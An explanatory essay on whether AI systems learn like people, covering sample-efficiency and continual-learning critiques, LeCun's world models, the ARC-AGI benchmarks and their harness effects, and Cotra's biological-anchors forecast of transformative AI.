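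Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that use a great deal of computing tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. Supporters of LLMs often cite it, but Sutton suspects that, by the same argument, LLMs may lose to systems that learn from their own experience. LLMs depend on a stock of human writing, while those systems could keep using more computing without running out of material.

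Reinforcement learning has narrowed the gap he describes. A model can attempt a programming problem, fail the automatic tests and adjust, so it learns from the results of its own attempts. But the developers still choose the problems and the scoring, and the model stops learning when they release it, because its parameters are fixed from then on.

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, has a related complaint. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and he considered this their most fundamental problem. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.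 This is why he believes that research matters again, "just with big computers", as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him. He expected something important to remain missing even with more computing, though he did not predict that the gains would stop. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

Researchers call the amount a learner gets out of each example its sample efficiency. Driving is the usual illustration. The Transformer article's writer got a licence in Florida after 50 supervised hours at the wheel, while the AI system behind Waymo's robot taxis has driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven more than 100,000 times as far on real roads.

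This comparison somewhat overstates the gap. A 16-year-old has 16 years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. Waymo kept collecting miles long after its cars could drive, and they must meet a higher standard than a new driver. Waymo's system is also not an LLM. Even so, these corrections would have to be enormous to close the gap.

Patel's own objection, in a June 2025 essay, is that LLMs lack continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release. He had spent many hours trying to get LLMs to help with his podcast and found that their first attempts were often decent but that, unlike a new employee, they did not get better with feedback. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries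 to play, but nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes are.

The objection led Patel to predict a later date than many people in the industry did. He gave about even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any kind of office work. People who build the largest models also accept that something is missing. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead the Gemini programme, said in 2026 that he would probably have called its current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he said they still could not learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs.

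### Replies from the strong scaling view

The comparison with a child counts only experience since birth, but evolution had by then been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years. Newborns only minutes old already prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. A fairer comparison would set pretraining against evolution and childhood together. Karpathy has argued that pretraining is a substitute for evolution, though he stresses that it is a crude one, and that the fast learning comes afterwards, as it does in people.

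This reply claims a resemblance to people, but the human genome is small. Its roughly three billion letters fit into less than a gigabyte, and only part of it concerns the brain, so evolution cannot have handed down anything like the contents of the internet. It must have handed down a good way of learning, along with some useful biases, whereas pretraining fills a model with facts. Sutskever also objects that evolution might explain why people see and walk so well, but people learn mathematics and programming quickly too, and no ancestor needed either. He takes this as a sign that people have a better learning method.

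Another reply is that models learn quickly within their context. A model's parameters are fixed during use, but its predictions depend on everything in its context window, the text it can process at once. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model had seen almost no Kalamang in training, but according to Google it then translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

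The model picked up a new skill from one book, which is human-like in a real sense and counts against Sutton's picture of a system that can only repeat what people have said. But the skill disappears when the conversation ends, and a context window large enough for a grammar book is too small for a year of work experience. Developers get around this by letting a model write notes for its later sessions. Good notes help a great deal with facts and instructions, but much less with the kind of skill Patel's saxophone students were trying to learn.

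In their debate, Adam Brown answered LeCun without claiming any likeness between AI and people. He cited AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that learned very inefficiently, playing far more games than a person could in a lifetime, but still beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. If practice is cheap, the only drawback of inefficient learning is the money it takes, and the developer pays that just once. Each new teenager has to learn to drive from the beginning, but Waymo can copy what its system has learned into every car it owns.

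This is probably the best of the replies, but it depends on practice being easy to repeat. Go has exact rules, and a computer can play it millions of times overnight. Nobody has a simulator of a particular law firm, with its clients and past disputes. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested that the crisis would come well before AI learned as fast as people, even if it needed a hundred times more repetition. Another replied that if people need to see a task 5 to 10 times, such an AI would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations, and hardly anyone would put up with that in a colleague. Plentiful data therefore helps most with skills that many customers need and least with knowledge specific to one workplace. Many skills are shared, so an early upheaval is still possible.

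Believers in scaling can also argue that a missing ability may arrive with more scale or a small change. This has happened before, for example on the Word in Context test, where greater scale eventually brought a model above chance. In the same discussion, some readers of Astral Codex Ten argued that laboratories have practical reasons to leave continual learning alone. The laboratories already release new models every few months, they said, and a company whose copy had learned on the job would own a separate version of the model and have to start again with each upgrade. If scaling ever slowed, the laboratories could assign their researchers to continual learning.

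Other readers disagreed, citing the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He believes that developers cannot turn an LLM into a real continual learner by changing the training that follows pretraining, but he mentions this only in passing, without arguing for it. Neither side has demonstrated its claim. The reply also leaves open whether the result would resemble a person. If a laboratory retrained its model every night on the day's work, the model would in some sense learn lastingly, but not through anything much like human memory.

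So far the evidence favours the replies that don't rely on AI being human-like. The mathematical manuscripts and the translated program that Genewein and colleagues list came from systems with poor sample efficiency and, as far as anyone outside the laboratories knows, no lasting learning after release. The critics have described a real difference between models and people, but they have been much less successful at identifying which tasks it would prevent models from doing.

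### What the alternatives had shown by late 2026

Investors have nonetheless put large sums into other approaches. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. In March 2026 it raised 1.03 billion dollars at a valuation of 3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out that it had no product or research result of its own at that point, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would begin with fundamental research. A competitor, General Intuition, raised more than 650 million dollars within a year. ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* says it learns from recordings of video games, which show the consequence of each action. One of its models, trained on 10,000 hours of the car-football game Rocket League,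 simulates a match between four players in real time.

Both companies build world models, systems that predict what will happen next, especially as the result of an action. Fortune (2026) traces many current efforts to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. In 2022, LeCun proposed his version, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, even though nobody can predict exactly how each leaf on a tree will move. AMI Labs argues that generative methods work well for language but badly for such noisy data. A JEPA predicts only an abstract summary of the next moment, so it can omit details like the leaves.

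Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, with LeCun among the co-authors, describe a simple example. An encoder turns each video frame into z, a short list of numbers. A predictor takes this list and an action a, and predicts the list for the next frame, written ẑ:

ẑ(t+1) = predictor(z(t), a(t))

Loss = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λR

The squared term is the prediction error. If training minimised only this term, the encoder could end up turning every frame into the same list, which would make the predictions accurate but useless. R prevents this by penalising lists that do not spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. To reach a goal, the system encodes a picture of it and tries many sequences of actions inside the model. It keeps the sequences whose predicted end is closest to the goal and searches again near them. Then it carries out the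 first few actions, looks at the result and plans again.

LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. In simulation, it can push a T-shaped block into place or move a cube with a robot arm, and it plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on a large pretrained vision network. Meta's larger V-JEPA 2, which uses the same approach, plans an action in about 16 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that generates pixels, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). A robot using V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen.

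V-JEPA 2 is less helpful to LeCun's argument about children. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Getting a robot to pick up an unfamiliar cup this way is an achievement, but it is not sample-efficient.

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (May 2026), David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero prove that a JEPA recovers the true hidden variables behind what it sees, such as an object's position and speed, if those variables follow a bell-shaped distribution and the data cover the possibilities evenly. The team tested this on a simulated arm with two joints, as Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) explains. When the arm's positions were evenly spread, the variables the model learned accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles. When the arm was pursuing a goal,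 the figure never exceeded 50%. This is awkward for a theory inspired by children, because they spend much of their day pursuing goals.

*stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that success rates for most of the world models tested dropped sharply after mild changes to a scene, such as changes to an object's colour or shape. A toddler who can push a red block can also push a blue one. On this evidence, world models as of May 2026 generalised poorly, the same weakness that LeCun and Sutskever see in LLMs.

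Progress has been quick since then. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 17 million parameters to predict the world and choose actions at the same time. Across ten simulated tasks, where most goals were only 25 steps away, it succeeded in 93.5% of attempts, against 50.9% for LeWorldModel. On four tasks with goals 100 steps away, the rates were 46.2% and 10.9%. On physical robots, it did about as well as established methods. Balestriero worked on this model too, but LeCun did not.

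None of these results removes the objection about lasting learning. LeWorldModel learns from a fixed set of recordings and its parameters do not change while it plans, so it shares this limitation with LLMs. A November 2026 preprint by Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun comes closer to learning from surprise. Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* gives the example of a boat crossing a river with a hidden current. The boat steers left and lands two metres further downstream than the model predicted. To estimate where it would have landed after steering right, the method adds the same two metres to the model's prediction for steering right. This corrects for a disturbance absent from the model's training data without retraining it, but the correction is reliable only over short steps.

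AMI Labs wants one framework to cover robotics, finance and driving, but The French Tech Journal's *Observatory* noted in October 2026 that evidence for this had yet to appear. The company's stated aims also include persistent memory. LeCun gave no date for a first model when the company announced its funding.

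## ARC-AGI, a test meant to require human-like learning

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, criticized AI systems for needing far too much practice to learn each new skill, and he built the ARC-AGI test based on that criticism. For years it was the best-known example of a task that people found easy and AI could not do. By November 2026, the best model scored above 95% on all three versions.

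### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes him as saying that intelligence is a process and skill is its output. He argued that researchers were measuring the wrong thing when they compared programs with people at particular tasks, such as board games, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A high score may therefore reveal little about how well a system would cope with something new.

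His formal definition has several parts, but for a single task it amounts to roughly this:

efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

A task counts as difficult if it differs greatly from anything the system has practised. Intelligence is an average over a wide range of tasks. If two systems become equally good at a game, the one that needed ten rounds of practice is more intelligent than the one that needed ten million. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because Chollet defined its terms by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, and there is no general way to find those. He therefore also made a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. It requires almost no knowledge beyond what people have from early childhood, and it gives the test-taker very little experience of each task.

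A puzzle consists of a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the player has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One typical rule, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), is to remove everything except the largest structure. Suppose the first grid has a red shape of seven cells at the top and smaller blue and green shapes below it, and the second grid keeps only the red shape. The rule could be to keep the red shape, the highest shape or the largest. In the next pair, a large blue shape at the bottom stays and a small red one at the top disappears, which rules out colour and height. If the new grid has a yellow shape of nine cells and a red one of four, the answer is the yellow shape alone, and every cell has to be correct.

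Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering one does not help with the next. Chollet argued that the test could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

### Three versions

In 2024, Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs competitions on the test and has released two harder versions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the non-profit's paper on the newest version, describes how the versions differ.

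| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Grids of up to 30 × 30 cells | The same | Turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid |
| What the player has to find | A rule, often a simple one | Rules with several steps, or symbols with a meaning | What the controls do, how the game works and how to win |
| Time a person needs | About 30 seconds | About 5 minutes | Usually a few minutes |

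Nobody tells an ARC-AGI-3 player the goal. The player has to press buttons, watch what changes and guess what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the score for a level depends on the number of moves. If people need h moves and the AI needs a, the score is:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

An AI that needs as many moves as people do scores 100%, and one that needs twice as many scores 25%. Official runs stop at five times the human number of moves, at which point completing a level would earn 4%. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for failures elsewhere.

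Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so an AI that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%. The final result is the average over all games, so an AI can finish quite a few easy levels and still score close to zero.

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game. A typical person would probably not solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion if at least two of them finished every level. The human move count for each level is roughly the median among people who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up.

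### From near zero to full marks

GPT-3 scored zero on the first version in 2020. After four more years of scaling, GPT-4o scored 5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14%, according to ARC Prize. OpenAI's o1-preview reached only 18%. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, which could use an enormous amount of computing on each puzzle. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that o3 scored 75% at about $200 a puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000. Within a year, Gemini 3 Pro also reached 75%, at 49 cents a puzzle.

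The second version of the test restored the gap for a while. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0%, and the best model on a slightly later ARC Prize list scored 8.6%. By December Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%.

When the third version came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that gives a model its memory and tools during a test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2. The list does not separate the two harnesses, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the higher of Astra's two scores, so the November results probably come from similar conditions.

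A high score on one version of ARC-AGI did not reliably predict a high score on the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on the first version, and they scored 83.9% and 81.7% on the second. On the third, Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%. A difference in harness might explain some of this gap, but probably not a factor of 28. The abilities behind the three tests seem to arrive together in people, but anyone who expected the same of these models would have misjudged at least one of them.

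### How much the harness matters

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the lack of these features. With both enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under official conditions.

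TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had used the adapter. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best result on the Standard harness.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. For a comparison with people, the adapter is arguably fairer, because people don't lose their train of thought after every move. The adapter mostly improves the model's memory and doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge of the games, whereas a hand-built harness contains some of its designer's understanding of the game. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the foundation's early tests, a hand-built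 harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

If memory settings alone can triple a score, the very low results of early 2026 partly reflected how the test handled memory, so they were a poor guide to how well the models could learn.

### The record of the sceptics

ARC Prize began as an experiment to find out whether AGI needs new ideas, as Chollet believed it did. In a June 2024 podcast with Patel, he called LLMs a dead end on the way to AGI and said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Six months later, o3 had solved most of the first version of ARC-AGI. After the 2025 competition, ARC Prize announced "New ideas still needed", and the second version remained unsolved for about another half a year.

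The foundation also wrongly predicted that even an AI that could solve the new games would need many more moves than people. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize itself reports that its hypothesis was mistaken.

LeCun's best-known failed prediction is from January 2022. On Lex Fridman's podcast, he said everyone knows that an object on a table will move if someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, ChatGPT could correctly say what would happen to the object. His example was online by then, which may have helped, but models could also answer variations of it. The failed prediction does not refute his claims about physical skill, since a model can say what will happen to the object without being able to clear the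 table.

Marcus has a more mixed record. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring no massive advance, no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust solution to hallucination. GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025, and models continued to hallucinate. But o3's result, which came less than two weeks before the end of 2024, was a massive advance, at least on this test.

In an open letter to Elon Musk in mid-2022, Marcus also listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029, including converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The machine-checkable proofs and the translated program that Genewein and colleagues list suggest that the first two predictions may fail before 2029, although an existing program specifies what to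 write much more exactly than a description does. The prediction about cooking seems more likely to hold.

This small sample of famous predictions cannot show how often sceptics are right. The sceptics in it did worst when they predicted that LLMs would never manage a particular mental task, and better when they predicted that a weakness, such as unreliability, would persist.

### What kind of scaling succeeded

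The results favour the strong scaling view, but only in the wider sense that "scaling" has had since 2024. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that had only been through pretraining still did poorly on the first version of the test in March 2026, whatever their size. Scores rose once developers added reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation counts this as the new idea that was missing, though a supporter of the strong scaling view can call it a minor change to current methods. For somebody trying to predict when AGI will arrive, what the idea is called matters less than how long it took, and it came within months of ARC Prize offering a million dollars for a new idea.

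Some of the progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes that leading models have had such dense practice on the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In Chollet's formula, such practice increases the experience in the denominator, so a higher score need not mean more intelligence. The third version is harder to prepare for because its private games deliberately differ from the public ones, but a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games.

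Astra's runs were also expensive. Across the 55 games it played, the 99.9% run cost an average of about $342 a game and the 62.7% run about $475. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Costs can fall quickly, as they did between o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the price is weak evidence of a lasting difference. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

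*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the score counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each one without losing points. A person who wonders what a button does will usually just press it, while Astra can work through the possibilities first and save the move. Its advantage in moves could therefore come from far more thinking. The score also doesn't account for what a player learned before the game began, although Chollet's 2019 formula does.

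### Whether Astra's score shows AGI

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model (reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips such models run on, wrote that "AGI has arrived" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims only that the model "saturates" the test.

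ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they always respond to a move in the same way, which is true of very few jobs. The foundation had said before anyone came close to full marks that achieving them would not prove AGI.

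*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more general problem that tests like ARC may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) argues that a model that produces the right grid in the first version of ARC may not have learned the rule in a way it can reuse, so the paper tests models on closely related uses of the same rule.

Cognizant's small model is a good reason to take these doubts seriously. It has 75 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's, and was trained only on ARC puzzles, for about four hours on one graphics processor. Cognizant, whose own researchers built and tested the model, reports that it solved about 76% of the first version's public evaluation puzzles. It scored only about 17% on the second version. The model cannot hold a conversation or do anything else we associate with a mind, yet on the first version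 it did about as well as o3 had on a similar set of puzzles less than two years earlier.

Astra is far more capable, but the way it plays is not obviously human either. Unlike a person playing for twenty minutes, it writes itself notes in its own algebra, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to two moving parts. When the testers let it run code, it also built separate programs for a maze game to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols.

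An observation is strong evidence for a claim only if it would be much less likely if the claim were false. Passing Chollet's test was supposed to be strong evidence of human-like learning, because systems without it were supposed to fail. A pass stopped being good evidence once systems with little resemblance to people could achieve it. The earlier failures had been weak evidence too, at least about when AI would pass. AI may well have still lacked human-like learning when it scored 0.50% in March 2026, but that didn't mean the games would take years to solve. To find out whether models learn the games as people do, researchers would have to compare how they play, for example whether they get stuck on the same levels and try the same wrong ideas first. ARC Prize has recordings of both people and models playing.

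## A 2020 forecast based on the computing power of the brain

Forecasters tried to predict when human-like machines would arrive long before ARC-AGI existed. They usually estimated how many operations the brain performs each second, then extended the trend in computer prices to find when a machine that fast would become affordable. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that a supercomputer would have the power of a human brain before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain around 2020. He expected that by 2029 machines would routinely pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation.

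The hardware arrived roughly as Moravec and Kurzweil expected. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) puts the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 400 times its central estimate for the brain. But nobody knew how to make Fugaku do what a brain does. Both men had recognised that a fast computer also needs the right software, though Moravec thought computing power determined how fast AI progressed.

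Machine learning lets forecasters include the software, because training produces it at a measurable cost. The best-known forecast of this kind is the "biological anchors" model by Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Joseph Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), by which she meant a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

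### From the brain to a training requirement

The model starts with Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus.

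Cotra assumed that engineers would do somewhat worse than nature, so her transformative model needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second. For most of her anchors, the cost of training is then:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and D is the number of data points, which grows with the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A moment is enough for predicting the next word, but running a company might require years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

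One of her own calculations shows how the formula works. She estimated that a model able to learn a new video game within minutes might need 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and an hour of play per data point. If it needed only as many data points as a mammal's genome has bytes, about 750 million, the cost would be:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10⁸ = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

In 2020 that much computing cost around $2.25 million. Researchers had tried to build such models and failed, which Cotra took as evidence that training usually needs far more data than the size of the genome suggests.

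Cotra used six comparisons with biology and gave each a probability. The weights below are hers, and the medians come from a 2022 explanation of the model by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | What training would require | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computing a brain does by age 32, plus an allowance for worse engineering | 10²⁸ | 5% |
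| Neural network, short horizon | A network of about brain size, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | The computing of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
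| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The evolution figure assumes 10¹⁶ seconds of history and, at any moment, 10²¹ animals that each perform 10⁴ FLOP a second, about as much as a tiny worm. The largest median is ten trillion times the smallest, so the forecast depends heavily on the weights. Cotra says the weights are judgments and that others might reasonably choose differently.

### A lifetime of computing

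The lifetime anchor is the easiest to understand and the closest to the idea that a computer with as much "experience" as a person should become like one. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

According to outside estimates, OpenAI used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. GPT-4 still learned nothing lasting from its conversations, so anyone who had expected a twentieth of that computation, 10²⁴ FLOP, to produce a human-like mind was wrong.

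Cotra had not expected it, and set the median for this anchor about a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, before making a further correction. One reason was that AI systems need far more data than people do to learn. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Another was a comparison in which human inventions typically cost a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much to make as their natural counterparts. The third was that a model would have to acquire in training whatever useful biases evolution gives babies.

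Even with the higher median, she gave the lifetime anchor little weight. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, and several companies could have paid for a thousand times more. If that much computation were enough to transform the economy, she argued, somebody would probably have done it, or AI would at least have been earning much more money. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability, and she gave the rest a weight of 5%.

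GPT-4 used only a fiftieth of 10²⁷ FLOP, so it did not test Cotra's version of the anchor. Later models probably have. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP about three years after GPT-4, and better algorithms have made each operation more useful than it was in 2020. No change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed so far, which is evidence against the anchor but does not refute it, because Cotra also gave some probability to much higher compute requirements.

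### Turning the requirement into a date

To get from FLOP to a year, Cotra projected three trends. She expected the price of computing to halve about every 2.5 years. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years. Over ten years, with 2.5 years for the algorithms, these trends multiply to:

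16 (price) × 32 (spending) × 16 (algorithms) ≈ 8,000

Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve mainly on a study of image recognition, which had found that the computing needed for a fixed level of accuracy fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because many researchers had worked directly on that narrow test, whereas nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model that did not exist yet. She also said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecast.

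According to Epoch AI, the forecast put the chance of transformative AI at 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her median was 2090 under more cautious assumptions and 2040 under more aggressive ones.

In 2020, a median of 2050 was a fairly bold forecast, though it now looks late. Toner recalls a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue that advanced AI had just over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. The 2050 forecast mattered because Open Philanthropy was one of the largest funders of AI safety. A commenter with some inside knowledge recalls in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that the foundation's view in about 2020 amounted to a median of roughly 30 years, but does not think it set out to promote that view.

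In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own median ten years earlier, to about 2040. She now gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 35% by 2036. AI had progressed faster than she expected, and training with short horizons looked more promising. But she had also lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, which accounted for part of the shift.

### A forecast of effects

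Both dates were forecasts of transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world, not by its likeness to a human mind. In Cotra's report, that effect is something like raising economic growth from 3% a year to 30%. A collection of machines very unlike people could do that, while even a perfectly human-like machine might not if it cost more to run than a person's salary. In 2020 she already expected short-horizon networks to be able to take over more than 5% of paid work, including customer service, routine programming and research assistance. Such a network would not have to learn or plan as people do.

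Human likeness comes into the model through the horizon lengths. Cotra thought that a transformative model might need some ability that evolution refined over a long time, such as learning new skills from few examples. If so, training might require feedback over months or years, as evolution did. The long-horizon, genome and evolution anchors all build on this idea and together have 35% of the weight. In this model, requiring a human-like ability increases the computing power needed for training and makes the date later, although people often associate the expectation of human-like AI with early dates.

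The model also treats brain size as a rough scale of ability. Cotra wrote that AI systems in 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and that this did not seem obviously inconsistent with what people observed. But GPT-3 could write a passable news article and had no body to control, so it is hard to place on a scale that runs from bees to people. The comparison does little harm in estimating the cost of training, but it would be a poor way to predict which jobs AI can do first.

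### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in a December 2021 essay. He argued that brains and machines use computing so differently that the amount a brain needs cannot be used to predict when AGI will arrive. He also expected researchers to discover methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Scott Alexander paraphrases him in *Bio Anchors* (2022) as predicting that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another estimate based on biology that puts AGI 30 years away.

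One reader's comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives a reason to think he was right about the difference. In 2022 DeepMind researchers had shown that developers were training models that were too large on too little data. An AI company can often fix this by collecting more text. An animal would need to live longer or take in more each second, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be if animals could easily get more experience. A model much smaller than a brain might then match the brain's ability by training on more data, and the brain's speed would be a poor guide to how large the model has to be.

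Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. In her model, the brain is what Epoch AI calls a "proof of concept" that general intelligence is possible with a certain amount of computing, and it does not have to be a blueprint. Training one enormous network is an unusually wasteful way to build AI, so if someone finds a better way, AI will arrive earlier. Karnofsky defends the method on these grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

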